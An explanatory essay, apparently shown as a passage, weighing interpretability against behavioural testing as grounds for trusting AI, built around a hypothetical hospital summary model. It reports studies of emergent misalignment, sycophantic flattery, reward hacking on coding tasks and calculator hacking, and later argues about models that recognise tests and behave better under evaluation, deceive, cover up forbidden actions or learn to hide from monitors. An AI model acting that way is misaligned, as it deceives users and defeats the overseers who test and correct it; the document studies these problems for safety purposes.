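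They took 500 concepts and used each method to make the model work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. If the concept were the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the model would have to mention the bridge while still doing what the user had asked. They used ten instructions per concept, half to choose the steering strength and half to score the result. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), which counts as zero if any of the three is zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero.

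Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it.

| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Adding the concept (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns changes to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
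| LoRA (fine-tuning that adds a small set of weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting easily beat the other methods. The probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for adding one. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder feature made detection much better but steering slightly worse. As in the work on GPT-J, researchers could find where a model represents something without learning how to change it. The main exception was a method that Wu and colleagues designed themselves, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering. It scored 0.938 for detection and 0.543 for steering. With every steering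 method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

Some of the autoencoders' poor performance came from badly named features. Wu and colleagues relied on automatic labels, which they say often miss abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead named features by matching them to the topic tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They kept only the best matches and used them to steer the larger Gemma model. On several of the websites' topics, steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original test, but still below prompting.

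Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features that matched best, so their scores do not show how well a typical feature works. Encouragingly for debugging, they also found that features selected only because they responded to a topic usually made the model write about that topic too. This is the kind of predictable effect that Lee and colleagues ask for. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can confirm that a feature has the right name.

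Both studies tested adding a topic, whereas the hospital wants to remove an error without losing true entries. Wu and colleagues mention a more favourable result on a task closer to the hospital's, in which Karvonen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, in its code. No competing method controlled the behaviour better without doing more harm to the model's other abilities. Lee and colleagues, apparently describing the same work, say almost the opposite, that it made the model better at regular expressions.

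### OpenAI's repairs of misaligned models

The best evidence for the debugging view comes from OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it malicious in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained versions of GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code or incorrect advice. One version, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, included robbing a bank among its suggestions when a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

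To find the cause, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o. They asked the model the same 44 questions before and after the bad training and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features near the top of the ranking to see which made it misbehave. This left ten features. In ordinary text, the strongest responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed their misbehaviour.

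This largely meets the conditions of Lee and colleagues. The researchers used a fixed measure of misbehaviour and allowed at most 10% of answers to become incoherent. Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, as we would expect if the features caused the misbehaviour. Steering the same features also worked in models trained on different kinds of bad data. In the main comparison, the rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

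A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports a second way to repair the same models. The researchers looked for features that the bad training had weakened. The most weakened one is especially active at the start of the assistant's reply and seems to represent the model's normal helpful character. Strengthening it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four models with public weights. Steering single features brought misaligned models almost back to normal, and steering in the opposite direction produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models.

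Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace the features back to training text. They searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Training a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on artificial questions and answers with the same content did.

These faults were unusually easy to debug, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had questions that reliably triggered it. They could also compare the model before and after brief training on narrow material, so the fault was likely to be one of the largest differences between the two versions. The hospital's engineers, by contrast, have an occasional error that probably developed during the model's original training, and they have no version without the error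 for comparison. Some experiments are a harder test because investigators must find a planted fault without knowing what it is.

Wang and colleagues also repaired a model without using the feature. They took the version trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct code. About 120 examples were enough to reduce its misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The researchers had a convincing explanation of the fault, but someone who knew nothing about personas could have made the same repair.

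### GPT-4o's flattery and the case for testing and retraining

Developers may not need to look inside a model if they can find its faults by testing and fix them by retraining. In April 2025, OpenAI found a fault in GPT-4o that nobody had planted. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on April 25 made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version on April 28.

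OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the incident, announced changes to training methods and to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. It explained, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" when preparing the update. This explanation gives a cause in the training process but does not identify anything inside the model.

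Potts (2025), a Stanford interpretability researcher and member of the AxBench team, uses the case as evidence against his own field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He writes that, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit behind the flattery, traced it to particular activations or was warned of it by an analysis of the model's internals. People noticed it in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it through training and the system prompt. Potts says he would be convinced that interpretability could help with safety if it had played a meaningful part, but he still has no such success story to point to.

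He thinks interpretability has some use, and lists several cases in which it led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, led to improvements in a different family of language models. This shows that interpretability can help researchers design new models, but not that it can help engineers trace a fault in an existing one.

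The case supports the objection, but not every fault can be repaired this way. OpenAI could go back to an earlier version because the fault was new. The hospital cannot do this if every version of its model has confused atrial fibrillation with a prescription for warfarin. Going back also undoes any improvements the update made.

Testing did not fully succeed either. Goodfire points out that the problem became apparent only when users reported it, although OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "off". Ho argues that better tools might have let the company find out what had changed. One obvious method would be to compare features before and after the update, as Wang and colleagues did with their badly trained models, but Ho reports no such test on the faulty update. A further warning might not have stopped the release anyway, since the company went ahead despite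 its testers' unease.

### What retraining can leave behind

A better reply from defenders of debugging is that retraining may hide a fault without removing its cause. Retraining rewards a model for better answers to examples that engineers choose. The hospital could train its model on several hundred corrected summaries until it stopped inventing warfarin in them. But if the model still linked the diagnosis to the drug, the error might return when a doctor asked it for a letter to a patient's pharmacist.

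Wang and colleagues found some evidence that this can happen. They fine-tuned one copy of the misaligned model on correct code and another on correct health advice. Both treatments almost eliminated malicious answers, with only 0.5% remaining after training on health advice. But the copy trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the other copy. They suggest that training on a different subject may mainly suppress the general misbehaviour, while training on the original subject does more to reverse what the model had learned.

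They also showed that a model can pass a behavioural test while its internals are already changing. When they trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad examples, but the models still scored 0% on the test for misalignment. In the mixtures they tried, misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before and it had become more deceptive on other tests.

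A developer who looked only at the main test would have passed these models. The feature was a useful warning sign, but the researchers knew to watch it because they had already studied models that openly misbehaved. They don't know whether the same approach would find a new kind of fault.

Steering can also hide the cause of a fault. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and may not fix related faults. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it give more factually incorrect answers, which depended on other features. Subtracting only this feature from a badly trained model might therefore make it less toxic without correcting its wrong advice about cars.

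The objection to retraining is sound, but it applies to any repair that engineers judge only by whether the original symptom has gone. The hospital may do best to retrain its model and then use interpretability to check whether the link between atrial fibrillation and warfarin has weakened. The engineers can only check this if they have identified the right link.

### When several mechanisms fit the same behaviour

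Researchers looking for the mechanism behind a model's behavior may find more than one candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) separates two parts of a mechanistic explanation: what procedure the model follows, and where in the network it carries out that procedure. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have set. A common standard for a circuit is how closely its predictions match those of the full model. If two different circuits match equally well, researchers cannot use that standard to choose between them. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that explanations were not unique at any stage of the process.

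Several explanations can also be true together. OpenAI's researchers could repair the same models by weakening the toxic persona or by strengthening the helpful assistant, and they think the bad training had affected both. In other cases the explanations conflict. Lee and colleagues imagine a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article "el", and a neuron that is active whenever it does. If every doctor in the examples is a man and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell whether the neuron responds to the profession or to the gender. The program is biased if the neuron responds to the profession, but if the neuron responds to a gender stated in the text, the program's choice of article is not evidence of bias.

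The hospital's engineers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose all the patients with atrial fibrillation in their test records are over 75. The feature they found may represent either the diagnosis or old age. In either case, weakening its connection to "warfarin" removes the false entries from the test records, so the engineers could reasonably call the repair a success. But if the feature represents old age, they have learned nothing about what the model will write for a 50-year-old with the same diagnosis.

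Somani accepts that several explanations may fit. He requires only that the mechanisms engineers identify are enough to explain and control the behaviour on the chosen set of inputs, and that a search for counterexamples would reveal any other way the error could arise. This is a reasonable standard for a repair, but it doesn't help the doctor with a patient who falls outside the set. Gao argues in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* that understanding mechanisms is especially valuable when hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the outside. The feature that could represent age or diagnosis shows that hypotheses can be hard to tell apart from the inside too. The simplest way to decide between those two is to give the model the records of some younger patients with atrial fibrillation and read what it writes.

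## The view that trust comes from observed behaviour

Reading what the model writes about younger patients is a behavioural test, one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Some researchers and philosophers think such tests are also the proper basis for trust. In their view, the hospital doctor should ask how often the summaries have been right, and an engineer's account of the model's internals adds little that she needs.

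The shortest argument for this view uses two of the meanings of trust that Lipton distinguished. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a good enough record of performance is grounds for it, without any understanding of the model. If trust means feeling at ease with the model, it may depend on understanding but serve no purpose.

Lipton also points out that developers may train a model for one objective while its users have another. His example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. Its forecasts may be accurate, but it does not correct for racial bias in its training data or for how its forecasts can keep some neighbourhoods over-policed. Someone could reasonably trust the forecasts without trusting the model to direct patrols.

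This avoids the dilemma, but it isn't a direct argument for interpretability. A high score on the wrong measure is a poor reason to trust a model, and the obvious remedy is a better measure. Lipton himself suggests that richer performance measures could capture what matters for some problems, though he thinks fairness is harder because people struggle to define success. He also warns against giving up predictive power just to satisfy institutions that are biased against new methods.

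### Shen's contract and the evidence for it

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues the same idea formally. He claims that being able to run a model without seeing inside it is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. He was arguing against a common opinion. The American standards agency NIST, for example, had written that explainability is necessary for determining whether an AI system is trustworthy.

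He treats an AI system as a tool, a function f that always returns the same output for the same input. If the system makes random choices, he counts the random seed as part of the input. Some philosophers would say that nobody can trust a tool. As *When the Algorithm Speaks First* explains, we rely on a bridge but trust a colleague, because only the colleague can break a commitment. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley concludes that doctors can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. Ferrario and colleagues answer that trusting an algorithm can mean relying on it while monitoring it less. This weaker kind of trust is enough for the hospital doctor, who wants to know whether she can stop opening the record.

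Shen takes the idea of a trust contract from Jacovi and colleagues and gives it three parts: a distribution of inputs, a set of tasks that measure the model's behaviour, and a rule that returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The hospital's inputs could be the records of adult inpatients with typed notes. The task could be to count the medicines that each summary wrongly adds or leaves out, and the rule could require such errors in fewer than one summary in 1,000. A model's trustworthiness is then

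P(S = 1 | B),

the probability that it succeeds at the contract, given B, the available evidence about its behaviour.

Each piece of evidence in B comes with a conclusion it is meant to support, and Shen grades the evidence from 1 to 5 for correctness, relevance to the contract and ease of understanding. The pharmacists' year of checks would score well on all three. A mathematical proof could score nearly 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance if it concerned something the doctor did not care about. Relevance is easy to overestimate. Developers of early medical models tested them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that the models would work at another.

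Because the probability depends on B, two people can assign different scores to the same model. A pharmacist who has seen a year of checks should be more confident than a patient who has not. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the formula measures how much trust someone's evidence warrants, while trustworthiness is a property of the model.

Shen then describes four levels of access to a model, which he calls a ladder:

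| Level | What the person can do | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they do not know the model exists | A patient whose doctor never mentions the summaries |
| 1 | Give examples of inputs and outputs, but run the model only to a limited extent | A doctor who sees summaries of her own patients |
| 2 | Run the model at will on any input, without seeing inside | Pharmacists with a test account and an archive of records |
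| 3 | Run the model at will and understand how it reaches its outputs | Engineers, if their analysis of the model is accurate |

The main argument is that being able to run a model on any data and any task is enough to judge whether it will fulfil a contract. Level 2 gives people that ability, so it is sufficient. Level 3 adds only an understanding of the internals, which is therefore unnecessary.

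### How much follows from the definitions

The claim of sufficiency is almost true by definition, because Shen defines contracts entirely in terms of behaviour and level 2 as the access someone needs to answer any question about behaviour. The debatable step is his earlier assumption that people can express everything they want from a model as a computable function of what it does. He admits that this is hard for ethical principles, and that the difficulty has led others to prefer interpretability. He advises people to keep working on the definitions. Until that work succeeds, an employer who wants a hiring model to be ethical has no complete contract to test it against.

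Evaluators can run a model on any record, but no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of the 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word records that Somani counts. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort in practice. The pharmacists also cannot run the model on next year's records. Shen distinguishes estimation, in which evaluators have plenty of samples from the contract's own inputs, from inference, in which they must reason from other data. Inference depends on an assumption about how the two sets of data are related, and running the model more often does not justify that assumption. If the supplier updates the model, f changes and the old results are weaker evidence.

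The argument still refutes the claim that people must understand a model to have good grounds for trusting it. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually learn to trust the device. NIST's statement was general, so a few exceptions disprove it, though these examples do not show that testing is enough for every contract a hospital might care about.

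Shen's other claim, that interpretability is not sufficient, is more modest in the body of the paper than in its title. In the body, he limits it to "many real problems" and accepts that knowing the internals can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. For complicated systems he relies mainly on analogies, which are persuasive. Programmers who have read a large program still test it, and medicine requires trials even of drugs that should work in theory.

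He also cites Rice's theorem, less helpfully, to support the claim that some questions about programs can be answered only by running them. The theorem rules out any single method that answers such a question for every program, and running a program may not answer it either, because the program may never stop. A language model that reads a limited text and writes a limited answer, however, always stops.

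The hospital doesn't have to choose between testing the model and looking inside it. As Shen notes, anyone who can see inside a model can almost always run it too. His formula leaves open whether to look inside as well as test, because B can include findings about the internals. One finding he lists is that an image model had learned to recognise chocolate sauce by the spoons that often appeared beside it. Anyone who knows this can predict that the model will see sauce in a photo that shows only a spoon, and should lower P accordingly.

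### What Shen concedes

The spoon example also illustrates Shen's concession that interpretability needs less data. Someone who knows the model's rule can think of a photo that would fool it before collecting any. Similarly, engineers who know that atrial fibrillation makes their model more likely to write "warfarin" know which records to test first, while pharmacists who sample at random might take a long time to find the error.

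He concedes that understanding a model also helps when the contract is vague. A person may see how a model works, conclude that it is unfair, and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates. But he thinks developers should write the contract before building the model, and worries that people who start with a finished model will look for something it happens to be good at.

His most important concession is that interpretability is especially good at showing that people should not trust a model. If a model reasons wrongly about something, people have grounds to distrust it on every input where that matters, but even dozens of findings that it has learned "the right things" would not guarantee that it will perform well. The students who distrusted the wolf classifier once they saw that it relied on snow had this kind of negative evidence.

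The contrast is sound, but even a negative finding needs a test. Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override information built up in others, and a harmful-looking pattern might likewise have little effect on the model's output. Someone who finds the spoon rule should test it by showing the model a few spoons without sauce. This takes minutes, far less time than certifying that a model works well.

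Shen also sees drawbacks in interpretability. An explanation can be wrong, so users have to trust it as well as the model, and people sometimes rely too much on a model because it looks understandable. He also doubts that debugging needs interpretability, because a bug is unwanted behaviour that tests can reveal and developers can correct by changing the training data or the training goal. OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o's flattery fits this description. However, some copies of OpenAI's misaligned model still wrote insecure code after retraining on health advice, which is a reason for caution about correcting bugs this way.

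### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque AI by pointing out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. London argued that if doctors can accept these drugs because trials show that they work, they can accept a well-tested model on the same grounds. He called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "simply a lethal prejudice", because patients suffer when such a model misses their disease.

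Medicine also gives reasons to be wary of convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. A doctor who trusted a summary because the engineers' account of it seemed plausible could make a similar mistake.

London would restrict each system to the decisions for which tests have shown it to be accurate, which amounts to a narrow trust contract. In London's view, a good score on one task does not justify using a model for another. The pneumonia model's predictions were right for patients with asthma under normal care, but that did not make it safe to use for deciding who needed that care.

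Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accuracy does not guarantee better health for patients, because a model helps only if doctors respond sensibly to its output. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would produce better results, and Hatherley and colleagues cite research finding that this is more likely when the algorithm seems opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. They also cite Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. They do not want to ban opaque systems, but they think that always putting accuracy first could be a lethal prejudice too.

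The reply is right that a model's accuracy is different from its benefit to patients. But the best way to measure that benefit would be a trial that gave one group of doctors the accurate model and another group the understandable one, and compared their patients' outcomes. Running that trial would require no knowledge of either model's internals. The reply therefore gives hospitals a reason to test doctors and models together, but it does not refute the claim that trust should rest on results.

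The choice that divides London from Hatherley and colleagues is also less relevant to language models. They mostly compared complex models with simpler ones that people can read. A hospital probably has no readable model that could write its summaries. If engineers study the language model it already uses, they spend time and money but give up no accuracy.

### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use a theory they call computational reliabilism to explain why results can be enough to justify trust. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a system's results if they come from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their hypothetical example, medical staff cannot follow how a system called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses, but they may still believe its answers if they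 have good evidence that it is reliable.

This evidence comes in four forms. Developers can compare the system's output with known solutions and experimental data. They can check its robustness, meaning whether a result reflects something real or only a simplification in the model. They can also examine its record of success and failure, and ask experts to judge it. The hospital's pharmacists supplied the comparison and the record, and could add expert judgement by asking senior doctors to review some summaries.

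Reliability in this sense is a property of the process as a whole. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, explains that the theory allows for occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. A doctor could therefore be justified in believing a list of medicines that includes a false entry for warfarin. Any good evidence short of proof can sometimes support a false belief, so this problem is not specific to the theory.

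Durán and Jongsma also argue that looking inside a model only moves the problem of trust to another algorithm. To explain an opaque algorithm, researchers use a second one that shows what the first is doing, perhaps as a heatmap or a decision tree. If the second is opaque too, they need a reason to believe what it shows, and a third algorithm would raise the same question.

This is a fair warning to anyone impressed by an attractive picture. But their own theory offers a way to stop the regress. If a good record can justify trust in dose-AI, it can also justify trust in the tool that explains dose-AI. Researchers could plant faults in models, count how often the tool finds them, and rely on it to that extent.

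The paper is also inconsistent about transparency. It introduces computational reliabilism as a theory that "does not require transparency", but later adds transparency to the indicators of reliability and calls it "necessary, although not sufficient". Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, noticed the conflict and asked for an explanation. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, repeated that their theory is an alternative to transparency and that others may add to the list of indicators. They did not explain the word "necessary", and their argument is more coherent without it.

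A more serious objection from Véliz and colleagues is that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine an algorithm that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when a scan is unclear, the algorithm correctly treats their postcode as a sign of serious disease. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still uses the postcode, so some patients have operations they do not need. The mistake is hard to notice because removing a harmless tumour looks like a successful treatment. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. Aspirin, by contrast, works the same way from year to year.

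The factory example shows how knowledge of a mechanism could support behavioural testing. A hospital that knew that the algorithm used the postcode would know to test it again when the factory closed. Without that knowledge, the hospital would have to retest on a schedule and might not catch the change in time.

Even with a reliable result, people still have to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both may accept the prediction and put safety first. Similarly, the doctor in the hospital who reads a correct list of medicines still has to decide whether they suit her patient.

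In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers point out that people also judge each other by behaviour, without inspecting each other's neurons. We ask colleagues for reasons, change an assumption to see whether their answer changes, and notice when they contradict what they said yesterday. Chater and Myers suggest questioning AI systems in the same way throughout their use. They see the unreliability of a model's explanations as less of a special problem than it first appears, because people often invent plausible reasons for their own actions too. But they concede that a system could pass every such check and still be unreliable or deceptive. A model that has invented a prescription for warfarin could also invent a consistent story about who prescribed it, and the doctor would learn more by checking the patient's record.

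### What 3,000 clean runs can establish

Suppose the pharmacists check 3,000 summaries and find no wrong medicines. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and statistics gives a limit on how high it could plausibly be. If the failure rate is π and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the general solution, in which α is 0.05 for a 95% limit:

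upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 3,000 cases this is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. A model that failed once in every 1,000 summaries would have about a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If the hospital, or a company with many hospitals as customers, produced a million summaries, a failure rate of 0.1% would put a wrong medicine in about 1,000 of them. The test does not rule out that many failures, though there may be none.

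| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

Making the limit 1,000 times lower takes 1,000 times as many error-free runs. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check a summary, checking 3,000 summaries takes 250 hours and checking 3 million takes 250,000 hours. A larger test with a few failures can also be better evidence than a small test with none. The hospital's second model made four errors in 20,000 summaries, which gives an upper limit of about 0.046%, less than half the limit from 3,000 error-free summaries.

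Drug regulators use the same reasoning. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect never appears in a trial, they require a shortcut called the rule of three, which sets the upper limit on the side effect's rate at 3 divided by the number of patients. Regulators can accept a drug without knowing its mechanism, but they do not treat the absence of a side effect in a trial as proof that the drug never causes it.

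The rule also applies to subgroups, where the upper limits are much higher. Suppose that only 30 of the 3,000 patients had a mechanical heart valve, which normally requires warfarin. Thirty clean summaries give an upper limit of 9.5%. Even though the model made no errors in the whole test, a doctor cannot rule out that it gets the medicines wrong for nearly one in ten such patients.

The calculation also assumes the 3,000 cases are independent and the pharmacists notice every failure. For example, they learn less from ten summaries of the same patient's record than from ten summaries of different patients' records. Above all, it assumes the test records resemble those on which the hospital will use the model.

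### When use differs from the test

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows how misleading a test can be when this last assumption fails. He considers models that go wrong only on a certain kind of input, which is rare in testing but common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

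In the hospital, the trouble might come from letters scanned from paper. Suppose they appear in one test record in 10,000 but in one record in five at a clinic that starts using the model later. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 random test records include no scanned letter at all. A model that fails on every scanned letter would then look the same as one that handles them perfectly, although it would fail on 20% of the clinic's records. Srivastava proves that any estimate based on such a test must have an average error of at least

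(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for some model. Here ε is how common the troublesome input is in testing, δ is how common it is in use, m is the number of tests, and L is how much worse the model does on such inputs. With the hospital's numbers the result is 3.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1% that the pharmacists thought they had established.

This bound applies to evaluators whose test records are drawn at random. Pharmacists who think of scanned letters can test some, as Shen's level 2 allows. For evaluators who choose their own inputs, the minimum error Srivastava can prove in this example is less than 0.002 percentage points. He can get a large gap between testing and use in that case only by assuming that someone has hidden the troublesome input with cryptography, so that no evaluator could find it in a feasible time. Ordinary faults are unlikely to be hidden so well, though a model that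 detects tests and behaves differently in them could cause a similar problem. The pharmacists' main difficulty is that they may not think to test scanned letters.

Better methods can get more information from a limited number of tests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. To find out how often a model writes extremely long answers, for instance, a tester could run a batch of prompts, keep the 10% that produced the longest answers, generate variations of those prompts that produce answers at least as long, and repeat the process. If three rounds each keep 10%, and 30% of the final batch exceeds the chosen length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 runs, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

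This works because answers vary in length by degrees, so the search can move from long answers to longer ones. A false prescription is either in the summary or not, so the pharmacists would need a way to score near misses before they could use this search. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts artificially, and they warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

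OpenAI has tried to make tests resemble real use more closely. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then counted how many replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

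For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. Its predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, which is impressive for events that may occur a few times in 100,000 conversations. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was more useful where rates had changed substantially.

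The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

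A hospital could use the same method before it changes models. It could run last month's records through the new model, ask its pharmacists to check a sample of the summaries, and repeat the check after the switch. The second check would still matter because the first could underestimate the error rate. If the first predicted a wrong drug in one summary in 5,000 and the real rate was five times higher, at one in 1,000, the model would fail the contract.

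## The view that trust requires looking inside, and the middle position

Checking a model before and after it goes into use works only if the model behaves the same way when pharmacists are checking it as when they are not. Some researchers doubt that this will hold for very capable models. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable model can recognise a test and behave well in it.
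2. Its test results then stop predicting how it will behave in use.
3. A model's internal processes are harder to fake than its outputs.
4. Therefore, people need internal evidence before their trust in such a model is warranted.

### The argument from staged behaviour

Suppose the pharmacists always replace patients' names with codes before testing the model, but doctors send records with real names. Training rewarded the model on coded records. It now compares every medicine with the record when the record has a code, but checks less thoroughly when the record has a name. It passes all 3,000 of the pharmacists' checks. A model that checked every record equally thoroughly would pass them too, so the pharmacists can't tell from the results which model they have, even if they test three million more coded records.

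The pharmacists could put the names back, but a more capable model might then respond to a subtler clue, such as the absence of follow-up questions. Scanned letters were a problem because the pharmacists might not think to test them, whereas here they could test everything they can think of and still leave a clue that only the model detects. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and developers have already measured it in models they have released.

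Amodei is mainly worried about deceit. He compares testing a model for it to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but they are "very obviously unreliable". He also wrote, in April 2025, that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions, and he sympathised with both sides of the debate about whether this would happen. The evidence is stronger now. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that were off limits.

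Anthropic's target date of 2027 for detecting most model problems is weeks away. Amodei was in a hurry because he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Yet he opposed any law requiring companies to scan their models, because nobody could say what the law should require. If nobody can specify an adequate scan, a hospital can't insist on one before trusting a model either.

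A reader of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), a post by Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested why a model's internal processes would be harder to fake than its outputs. Companies work hard to make a commercial model sound like a friendly chatbot, so it may learn to say nice things whatever else it has learned. They put no such pressure on its activations, which may therefore be a more faithful guide.

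Amodei's warning about training a model to look good on a scan applies here too. A commenter on Gao's *An ambitious vision for interpretability* wrote that a model improved this way may learn to hide from the signal.

The argument also applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. The model makes the warfarin error whoever reads the summary, so ordinary tests remain good evidence about that error. The argument matters when a model can detect that it is being tested and its training has given it some incentive to behave differently during tests. The hospital may not know whether its model meets these conditions.

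Even someone who accepts all three premises can limit what the model can do instead of trusting it. Another reader of Nanda's post noted that AI control researchers mostly rely on showing that a model can't do something, because good behaviour is easier to fake than inability. The hospital could let its model write summaries but give it no way to change prescriptions. That would limit the damage, though a wrong summary could still mislead the doctor.

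### Understanding that carries over to new situations

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, hopes that a deep understanding of models will help people in situations they have never tested. In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which reveals little and often misleads the programmer. A programmer who opens a debugger may see at once that several assumptions were wrong.

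Gao wants knowledge that will outlast current models, because future ones will probably be very different. Someone who fixes a program by switching settings until it works can't predict when it will break again. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have more reason to expect it to keep working, and they may at least get a warning before it fails. For example, a hospital that knew its cancer algorithm used postcodes could have treated the factory's closure as a warning.

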